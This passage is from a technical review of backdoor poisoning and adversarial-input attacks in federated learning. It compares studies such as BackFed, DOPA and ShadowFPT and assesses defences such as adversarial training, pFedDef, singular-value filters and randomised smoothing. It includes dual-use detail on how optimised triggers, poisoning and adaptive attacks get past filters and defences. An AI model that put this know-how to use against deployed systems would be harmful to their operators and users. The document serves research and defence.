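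Optimised triggers succeeded on up to 60% of the test pictures before any client had poisoned the model. Dao and colleagues conclude that the triggers work as universal perturbations, but do not say which attack reached 60% or what the others achieved.

The next table shows the results under plain averaging. The success rates are percentages averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack in which success stayed above 50%.

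| Trigger | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST success | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| Edge-case pictures | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

On CIFAR-10, poisoning with a fixed patch reached 58%, and an optimised trigger without poisoning reached up to 60%. Combining the two methods came close to 100%.

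The lifespans of 299 rounds are about as long as the experiment could record, but they are hard to interpret because a trigger that succeeds on 60% of pictures without poisoning would stay above the 50% line even if honest training had completely erased the backdoor. The fixed patch's 263 rounds are better evidence of a lasting backdoor, because an arbitrary patch normally does nothing to a clean model.

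Dao and colleagues write that A3FL and IBA are weaker on FEMNIST, and suggest that small grey images leave less room for a good trigger. Their figures support this for A3FL, which did slightly worse than a fixed patch, but IBA still reached 97.6%. The size of the patch may explain the difference. A3FL could set 75 numbers on CIFAR-10 (5 by 5 pixels in three colours) but only 16 on FEMNIST, while IBA's generator was not limited to a patch. Dao and colleagues give no success rate before poisoning for FEMNIST.

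They also report an error in A3FL's published code, which allows input values between −2 and 2 after adding the trigger. They say the values must lie between 0 and 1. The error means a patch could be far brighter or darker than anything in a real picture. Fixing it made the attack significantly weaker, though they don't say by how much.

Whether the limits of −2 to 2 are wrong depends on how the program scales its images. They would be roughly right for normalised CIFAR-10 inputs, which span about four units. If Dao and colleagues are correct about the scale, the error would inflate both the result for the patch alone and the combined result.

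### What happens when a filter removes the poison

In BackFed, Dao and colleagues also tested filters meant to discard malicious updates before the server averages them. If an attack still works after a filter removes nearly all the poison, its success probably comes mostly from the input. Dao and colleagues do not use their results this way.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two filters, Multi-Krum and BackdoorIndicator. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to one another, and here it was also given the number of malicious updates to expect. BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless test task in the model and checks how each client's training affects that task.

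| Trigger | Poison removed by Multi-Krum | Attack success | Poison removed by BackdoorIndicator | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 83.0% | 12.2% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| A3FL | 84.5% | 60.5% | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| IBA | 81.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

Dao and colleagues write that the filters' detection of A3FL and IBA drops to near-random levels, but the table doesn't show this drop for Multi-Krum, which caught about the same share of malicious updates whichever trigger the attacker used. The optimised triggers still succeeded more often.

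With ten malicious clients in 100 and ten places per round, the server would receive about 300 malicious updates during IBA's attack, and BackdoorIndicator would let through about two. The attack still succeeded every time, so IBA's generator seems to need very little poisoning. A3FL's success rate fell to 17%, which suggests that its patch depends much more on poisoning.

This evidence is indirect. BackdoorIndicator discarded many honest updates too, so the final models differed in more than the amount of poison. Even two updates might have had some effect. If IBA's trigger needs almost no poisoning, it is also odd that no trigger exceeded 60% before the attack began, unless the generator improved a good deal over the 300 rounds.

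### A patch tested on an honest model

Qin and colleagues tested this more directly after noticing that DOPA sometimes succeeded on 40% to 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures even when Krum, which keeps only one client's update per round, had rejected every malicious update. They saved the optimised patch and tried it on a separate ResNet-18 model that honest clients had trained from scratch to 92% accuracy. The patch succeeded on 50.38% of the pictures.

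With poisoning and plain averaging, DOPA reached 100%. The attacker controlled one client in 100 and could expect the server to pick it only about five times. Neurotoxin, an older attack that hides a backdoor in weights honest clients rarely change, reached 0.76% under the same conditions. Optimising the patch therefore greatly helped an attacker with so few chances to poison.

Qin and colleagues report that DOPA succeeds 43% of the time under Krum and 46% under FLTrust, a defence that compares updates with one the server computes itself. The patch can do about as well with no poisoning, so those two defences may have stopped nearly all the poison. Without the honest-model result, a reader might conclude from the 43% that Krum had let through a weak backdoor.

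The result did not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. DOPA reached 78% there under plain averaging but only 0.88% under Krum, so poisoning seems to account for almost all of the attack's success. It may be harder for a patch to push pictures towards one class among 200 than one among ten.

The 50% figure comes from one patch and one honest model, and Qin and colleagues ran all their attacks with a single random seed. The patch scored 46% during optimisation, so its success rate did not drop when it was used on another model. The 50% figure could still be unrepresentative of other patches or target classes.

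SPA has no comparable test, because Zhu and colleagues always poisoned the model. They compared fixed triggers with optimised ones instead. On CIFAR-10, poisoning succeeded 68.05% of the time with a fixed pattern blended into the whole picture and 99.91% of the time with an optimised one. For a small pattern of pixels, optimisation raised the success rate from 53.97% to 97.9%. These differences measure the effect of optimising the trigger when the model is already poisoned. The effect of poisoning the model when the trigger is already optimised may be different.

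Zhu and colleagues also found that SPA stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after three malicious clients stopped attacking. They attribute this to how the poisoned model represents the trigger. The trigger's effect on an unpoisoned model could account for some of this persistence, but only a test on such a model could show how much.

### A frozen image encoder

Zhai, Li and colleagues (*ShadowFPT*, 2026) studied federations that adapt CLIP, a large public model that matches pictures with descriptions. The clients keep CLIP's image and text encoders frozen and train only a prompt, a short set of numbers that replaces words such as "a photo of a" in front of each class name. They simulated a federation of 20 clients, one of them malicious, with five classes per client.

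The attack uses a 32-by-32-pixel patch. Before federated training starts, the attacker fits the patch to the frozen image encoder so that a patched picture resembles both a description of the target class and pictures of it. During training, the attacker refits the patch to the current global prompt and then poisons its own prompt.

Zhai and colleagues tested the attack on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, removing parts of the attack in turn. The success rates are averages over nine ways of combining or filtering the clients' updates.

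| Version | Fitted before training | Refitted to the prompt | Poisoning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | No | Unclear | Unclear | 21.32% |
| Optimised trigger, no injection | Yes | Apparently not | No | 49.75% |
| Full attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90.36% |

The first row of the table probably includes poisoning, because a random patch alone is unlikely to send a fifth of all pictures to one class in a hundred. The rows therefore probably don't add one ingredient at a time. Poisoning with a fixed patch averaged only 0.27% in the same federation, so the random patch may also have improved during training.

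The second row is closest to an honest client that searches for an adversarial input, but the attacker fitted the patch to the image encoder and fixed descriptions, without using the final prompt. An attacker who waited until training ended could refit the patch to that prompt and would probably do better than 49.75%. The rise to 90.36% combines refitting with poisoning, so it likely overstates what poisoning adds.

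Zhai and colleagues call the unpoisoned version fragile under defences because its success rate fell to 25% with Krum and 32% with FLTrust. But this version had no malicious updates for those defences to reject. They must have changed the result by turning the honest updates into different prompts, and the patch worked better with some prompts than with others.

The full attack's 90.36% matches the result for the version that fitted its patch to public ImageNet photographs. The version that used only the malicious client's own data reached 84.28%. CLIP is also public, so an outsider with pictures of the target class could make the unpoisoned patch without joining the federation.

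### The same comparison in central training

The clearest measurements with and without poisoning come from outside federated learning. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on clean data and another after poisoning 1% of the data. They then attacked both with targeted PGD, using ten steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

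The attacker searched separately for each picture, on a surrogate. The table shows how often the victim gave the label that the attacker wanted.

| Surrogate | Clean victim | Poisoned victim |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% |

Poisoning raised the success rate by 34 percentage points on average. It helped most when the surrogate had a different architecture from the victim, a PreResNet18. The poisoner had in effect trained the victim to respond to changes that otherwise transferred poorly.

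A participant in plain federated averaging would not need a surrogate. The white-box searches described earlier almost always caused an error on undefended CIFAR-10 models at the same budget. Those searches accepted any wrong label, but a targeted search with the victim's weights would probably also do much better than 41% to 76%. If so, poisoning could add little.

Huang and colleagues also tested a single target label with central training. Poisoning raised the success rate of optimised changes by 25 points, from 74.82% to 99.91%, and that of a fixed patch by 99 points, from 0.52% to 99.87%. In this test, optimising the input made almost no difference once the model was poisoned.

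Optimisation mattered more when the attacker wanted a backdoor for every label. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, again with 1% of the data poisoned, optimised changes succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 24% for fixed patches. Optimisation may also matter more for a federated attacker, because averaging with honest updates weakens its poison.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

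All of these studies count an attack as successful only if the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Their figures therefore can't be set beside the transfer rates and losses of accuracy reported earlier, which count any wrong answer. They also differ from one another:

| Study | Allowed change | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackFed, CIFAR-10 | Small patch or generated trigger | Up to 60% | 97% to 100% |
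| DOPA, CIFAR-10 | Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 50% | 100% |
| ShadowFPT, Caltech101 | Patch of 32 by 32 pixels | 50% | 90% |
| Positive triggers, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for every number, new for each picture | 41% to 76% | 82% to 97% |

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but can replace those pixels entirely. The L2 norm of that change can reach √75, or about 8.7, compared with 1.74 for a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. The same patch must work on every picture.

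The value of the extra success depends on what the attacker wants. A mail user who has the final filter needs only one message that works, so raising the success rate from 50% to 100% might save a few minutes of searching. A fraudster who needs one particular scan misread would care more. Poisoning would also help an attacker who expects to lose access to the final weights, or who needs one sticker to work on objects that other people photograph.

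To measure what poisoning adds, researchers could train two federations with the same starting weights, data and choice of clients in each round. The attacker would behave honestly in one and poison the other. Afterwards, the attacker would run the same search on each final model, with the same budget, target label and number of steps, and test the results on pictures from outside the target class. Reusing a patch from an earlier round would put the honest attacker at a disadvantage, as in ShadowFPT.

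Testing a fixed pattern on both models would complete the comparison, giving four success rates. Huang and colleagues report all four for central training, but none of the federated studies does. It would also be worth testing changes optimised separately for each picture, since an attacker who can add a patch to a picture can often add a tailored change instead.

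## Which defences work when training was left untouched

When an attacker has trained honestly, the server can't identify the attacker by inspecting updates. A defence has to make the finished model harder to fool, keep attackers from reading it, or check the inputs that reach it.

### Why update filters find nothing

Many defences against poisoning look for updates that differ from the rest. Krum keeps the update closest to the others. For each weight, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages what remains. Suppose five clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for one weight. The plain average is 2.62, but the trimmed mean drops 0.8 and 9.0 and gives 1.1.

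Now suppose the fifth client is the mail user, who has trained honestly and sends 1.0 instead of 9.0. Both rules treat that value like any other. Kim and colleagues write that defences against poisoned data or models may not be effective against such a client. In fact, no test of the updates can reveal a planned attack, because until training ends the client sends exactly the updates it would have sent without the plan.

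A filter might reject the mail user's update anyway, perhaps because their mail is unusual. That keeps the update out of the average, but the server still sends the user the model.

Better filters also miss attacks that leave training untouched. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) proposes a filter for federated language models that clients adapt with LoRA, which freezes a large model and trains small added matrices. Traditional statistical defences failed in this setting, so its filter uses a trained classifier to recognise malicious LoRA updates. This may stop a poisoner, but an attacker who only searches for adversarial inputs after training sends no malicious update to detect.

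Filters are still useful against a client that combines the two attacks. If they remove all the poison, the attacker has only the optimised input, which on its own worked on about half the CIFAR-10 pictures in the DOPA test.

### Training on adversarial inputs

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs with their correct labels. In a federation, the clients and server together try to solve

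minimise Σₖ pₖ Eₖ[ max L(w, x + d, y) ] over w, where the maximum is over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Eₖ is the average over client k's examples, and pₖ is that client's share of the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for a change d, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed examples. The rounds run as in ordinary federated averaging, except that each client first uses PGD against the current weights to alter some of its own examples, then trains on them, usually mixed with unaltered ones.

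In the linear cat-and-dog example, the weights' absolute values sum to 40, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower a cat's score from 1.0 to about −0.25. Adversarial training favours weights that make this sum smaller. If the sum were 25 and the cat still scored 1.0, the attacker could lower the score by only 0.78 and would fail. But a classifier with smaller weights may have to ignore faint cues that each help a little, so it may misjudge some ordinary cats that it used to get right.

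### Accuracy, computing and skewed data

Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of ordinary accuracy in a federation of 100 clients and proposed a remedy, decision boundary based federated adversarial training (DBFAT). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The attacker had the model's weights and a budget of about 8/255.

| Training | IID, unaltered | IID, AutoAttack | Non-IID, unaltered | Non-IID, AutoAttack |
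|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.80 | 1.23 | 61.10 | 1.28 |
| Standard adversarial training | 58.75 | 22.09 | 15.27 | 8.63 |
| DBFAT | 72.21 | 24.25 | 52.24 | 21.20 |

Standard adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points on IID data and by more than twice that on non-IID data. The non-IID figure is uncertain, because another of the team's comparisons gives 46.84% for what seems to be the same method. Other studies found smaller losses. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 0.93 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and didn't fall on CelebA.

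Skewed data make adversarial training harder because a client can alter only the examples it has. *FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 classes divided equally among ten clients. Each client trains the model to resist attacks on its own ten classes but not on the other 90. When Dang and colleagues gave each of ten clients a single class, the global model did poorly on both ordinary and altered pictures. Adding a shared set of training examples improved both results, but this requires examples that the clients are free to share.

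DBFAT makes two changes to local training. It gives more weight to pictures near the decision boundary, using the number of PGD steps dᵢ that picture i needs before the model's answer changes:

ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ

If three pictures in a batch need 1, 3 and 6 steps, their weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. DBFAT also pulls the local model's output on an altered picture towards the global model's output on the original, because the global model has learned indirectly from every client's data.

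The weighting formula has little effect in large batches. In a batch of 100 pictures that need five steps on average, a picture that needs one step gets a weight of 0.998 and one that needs ten gets 0.98. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the weighting, ordinary accuracy fell by almost four points, which is hard to explain unless their batches were small.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. A ten-step search adds ten passes to the one that training needs, so a client that newly alters half its pictures each time averages six passes per picture. Kim and colleagues reduced this by reusing altered pictures for several rounds. They also found that robustness improved little beyond five search steps or once clients altered more than 30% of their data.

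Adversarial training of large models is slow even on good hardware. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) timed it in *Lorica* for ViT-L, an image model with about 300 million weights, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving vehicles. One local pass over the data took about 2,400 seconds. At that rate, their usual schedule of 50 rounds with five passes each would take about a week on one such computer.

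### Participants keep their advantage

Kim and colleagues tested whether adversarial training stops a client that attacks after training. Each client altered half of its training data, using the same search the attacker used later. The table compares federated adversarial training, adversarial training on each client's data alone, and pFedDef, the team's own defence.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered inputs | Participant's attack | Outsider's attack |
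|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Federated | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Federated | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | Separate | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
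| Fake News | Federated | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Separate | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On CIFAR-10, federated adversarial training raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.77 when an outsider attacked, but only from 0.00 to 0.30 when a participant did. The participant has the hardened model and can search it for remaining weaknesses. On Fake News, the dataset closest to email, the defence completely stopped the outsider's attack but had no effect on a participant's.

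The 0.77 may overstate how well the defence works. Kim and colleagues trained the outsider's surrogate model by federated averaging and do not mention adversarial training for it. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to share weaknesses, so an outsider who also trained the surrogate adversarially might do better.

### Adding personalisation

pFedDef combines adversarial training with FedEM, the personalised method in which each client mixes three shared models in its own proportions. The participant then no longer has the victim's exact model, and differences between models reduce transfer.

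Clients with powerful computers also alter extra data to help make up for weaker ones. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of similar data and the goal is to alter half of it. One client can't alter any, while the other can alter up to 70% of its share. If the second client altered only the usual 50%, a quarter of all the data would be altered. pFedDef has it alter the full 70%, which raises the total to 35%. The method keeps a separate count for each of the three shared models, so that none is left without enough altered inputs.

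Against participants on CIFAR-10, pFedDef reached 0.48, a relative gain of 60% over federated adversarial training. It did worse against outsiders, at 0.62 compared with 0.77, and was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 0.66 compared with 0.80.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If participants' attacks make up a share q of all inputs, overall accuracy is

- 0.93(1 − q) with no defence,
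- 0.80(1 − q) + 0.30q with federated adversarial training,
- 0.66(1 − q) + 0.48q with pFedDef.

The undefended model is the most accurate until about 30% of inputs are attacks, and pFedDef is the most accurate only above about 44%. This comparison treats every error as equally bad. An operator who considers one missed fraudulent email worse than many misfiled newsletters would accept a defence at a much lower share of attacks. On CelebA, pFedDef nearly doubled accuracy under a participant's attack without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

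On the Fake News dataset, most of pFedDef's gain seems to come from clients not sharing one model, since clients that did adversarial training on their own resisted attacks from other participants almost as well.

Kim and colleagues also tested pFedDef against poisoning. Ten of the 40 clients scrambled the labels in their training data, which lowered the accuracy of models trained without adversarial training. Both pFedDef and federated adversarial training reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on altered inputs prepares a model for abnormal data in general. The test covered only this crude kind of poisoning, so it doesn't show that adversarial training removes backdoors. Kim and colleagues also warn that pFedDef may not work with filters such as Krum, because the server has to average three models. Without a filter, a client could do damage by sending very large updates.

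### Filtering the input by singular values

In August 2026, Xiong and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter that processes each picture before it reaches the network. The filter treats a picture as a table of numbers x and uses singular value decomposition to write it as

x = U Σ Vᵀ

This expresses the picture as a sum of simple patterns. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the strength of each pattern, with broad shapes usually among the strongest and fine detail among the weakest. The filter multiplies the singular values by a mask M and puts the picture back together:

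filtered x = U (Σ ⊙ M) Vᵀ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The clients learn the mask along with the network's weights, so training can weaken the patterns that adversarial changes tend to exploit.

The table shows results on non-IID data in percent. Each range covers four attack methods, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered, adversarial training | Unaltered, with filter | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, with filter |
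|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 86.14 | 83.56 | 45–49 | 50–54 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 74.50 | 77.49 | 46–48 | 54–57 |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 93.56 | 94.05 | 27–33 | 28–36 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 90.75 | 92.00 | 23–26 | 25–29 |

The filter helped in every case, most with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. It helped only a little on SVHN, where the attacks still made the model misclassify most house numbers, although it classified unaltered ones very accurately. On IID data, accuracy under attack with the filter was much higher, at 80% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and 46% to 64% on SVHN.

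These figures are not directly comparable with the roughly 24% that DBFAT kept under AutoAttack, because Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's weights, while Xiong and colleagues' attacker had to make its inputs on a surrogate model and rely on them transferring to the victim.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Xiong and colleagues did not report an adaptive test, in which the attacker designs the search around their filter. Such tests are harder to pass.

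Suppose the linear classifier has weights of equal size and a simpler filter that erases every change to half of the input values. A cat scores 0.8 after filtering, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.74. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter spreads the change evenly over all the values and loses half of its effect, so the score falls by 0.63 and the classifier still outputs "cat". An attacker who knows about the filter changes only the other half of the values, so the score falls by 0.89 and the classifier outputs "dog".

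A participant can do the same with the singular-value filter, because the participant helped train it and standard software can compute gradients through a singular value decomposition. The attacker can run PGD on the filter and network together to look for changes that survive the filtering. The published algorithm averages the clients' weights but doesn't specify what happens to their masks, so the victim's mask might differ from the attacker's. If so, the attacker could search for a change that works with several plausible masks.

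pFedDef deserves a similar test. Every participant receives all three shared models and lacks only the proportions in which the victim mixes them. Because the proportions add up to one, that leaves two unknown numbers. Kim and colleagues had up to three clients average their changes to an input, and pFedDef held up well. From this they conclude that it would also resist an attacker who tries different proportions. But averaging finished changes is a fairly weak method, and an attacker could do better by searching for one change that raises the loss across many possible mixtures at once.

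An adaptive test also needs a strong search. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) says that adaptive attacks can get around even adversarial training.

### Large pretrained models

Recent work applies federated adversarial training to large models that someone else has trained on public data. Clients usually freeze most of the weights, which saves computing and communication.

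In Lorica, clients share small LoRA matrices inside a vision transformer, a type of image model, and each client keeps its own final classifying layer. With ViT-L, clients train only about 0.4% of the weights. Lorica uses 5.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11.4 for full adversarial training, and uploads an update in under a second instead of about 50 seconds.

Qi and colleagues tested Lorica on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients and the mid-sized ViT-B. With Lorica, the model correctly classified 60.8% of ordinary images and 57.5% of PGD-altered ones. The team's earlier method, Sylva, reached 55.0% under PGD, and the other methods reached 43% to 46%.

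Oddly, several of the other methods did better under attack than on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100, one scored 12.5% on ordinary pictures and 25.3% on altered ones. A competent attack on the same pictures can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. So the pictures differed or the attacks were too weak, and either way the 57.5% is less reassuring.

Qi and colleagues tested attackers who had either the client's complete model or only the public pretrained one. A fellow participant would have access between these two, with the shared LoRA matrices but not the victim's classifying layer. They did not test this attacker, who would be the most relevant one here.

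FedAPT instead adapts CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with descriptions. The clients train text prompts and a small network that turns those prompts into additional inputs for CLIP's image encoder. To help with skewed data, they also share a summary of their class names, so that each client's adversarial training partly accounts for classes it doesn't have.

After training on ImageNet, with ten different classes per client, FedAPT averaged 27.8% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack across 15 datasets, compared with 21.2% for the best alternative. But the L∞ budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the averages fell to 16.9% and 6.9%. FedAPT's advantage disappeared when every client had all the classes, which fits the explanation that it helps by filling in for classes that clients lack.

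### Guarantees against any attack

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one found later. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no input change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer. The proof holds even if the attacker has all the weights, so a participant has no advantage over an outsider.

The most common method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

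R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified distance is 0.64. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74, nearly three times the certified distance. To certify a change that large, the model would have to give the same answer on more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. In the linear example, the formula gives exactly the distance to the boundary, which is 1.39 for a cat that scores 1.0.

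The defender has to compute a certificate for each new input. Lin and colleagues write that a tight one typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, while the attacks described earlier often took ten steps. The model usually also has to train on noisy data, which can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a calculation based on a single run, which was up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, the calculation approximates part of the network by a straight line. Their statistical bound covers random sampling but not the error in this approximation, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

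*Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) brought smoothing into federated learning by having clients train on attacks against the smoothed model. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) studied when federation helps by dividing CIFAR-10 at random among 4, 10 or 20 clients and certifying the models against image rotations. With four clients, each had enough data to train a robust model alone. With 10 or 20, federated averaging improved certified robustness by more than 20%.

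They also found that clients' personalised models became less robust as they moved away from the global model. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who made clients' models differ as a defence, because the two teams measured different things. The certificate describes how stable one model's answers are against every attacker, while Kim and colleagues measured whether an input made on one model also fools another. Moving away from the global model can make a client's model easier to fool directly and still protect it from inputs made on another client's model. That protection is lost if the attacker obtains the client's own weights.

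A certificate covers only the kind of change its proof assumes. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes the usual guarantees as covering changes added to the input numbers. They wouldn't apply when a mail user rewords an advertisement. A certificate also doesn't make the answer correct. If the model already misreads a scan, the certificate may guarantee that small changes to the scan won't correct the error.

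### Withholding the model

An operator can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the final weights on a server or sealing them in trusted hardware, but how much this helps depends on what else the attacker has.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the strong outsider fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 model almost as often as a participant did, so hiding that model's weights would have achieved almost nothing. The outsider did much worse than the participant only when the model was adversarially trained. Hiding the weights and adversarial training therefore seem to work much better together than either does alone. Hiding the weights should be more effective against a lone client with little data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, such a client's plain surrogate had a transfer rate of only 2.49%.

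The drawback is that users have to send their inputs to the operator. A phone keyboard would need a connection for every suggestion, and a hospital would have to send scans to another organisation, which it may have joined a federation to avoid. Trusted hardware on the user's device removes the need to send inputs, where suitable hardware exists. Neither arrangement stops a former client from using an old copy, or an attacker from testing inputs by querying the model.

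### Screening inputs

A screen examines inputs as they arrive, so it doesn't matter whether the sender trained honestly. *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes defences for CLIP that work at this stage without retraining it. One relies on the observation that CLIP's response to adversarial images changes unusually little when small random noise is added. The operator of a federated model could use the same approach, although the studies were not about federated learning.

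False alarms can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is adversarial, and a screen catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 adversarial ones and 999 ordinary ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

A screen mainly stops attackers who don't know about it or can't test against it. If it runs on every client's device, a participant can include it in the search for adversarial inputs, as with the singular-value filter. A mail provider could keep the screen on its own servers, but a sender with an account there could still learn about it by seeing which messages arrive.

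### Updating often

Frequent updates work mainly against attackers who can't get the new model, such as a former client with an old copy or an outsider with a stock of altered inputs. Retraining the model from a new random start should stop more of these attackers than a few further rounds of training, but the operator has to repeat most of the original training.

A current participant can simply search again on each new version, at a tiny fraction of what the update costs the operator.
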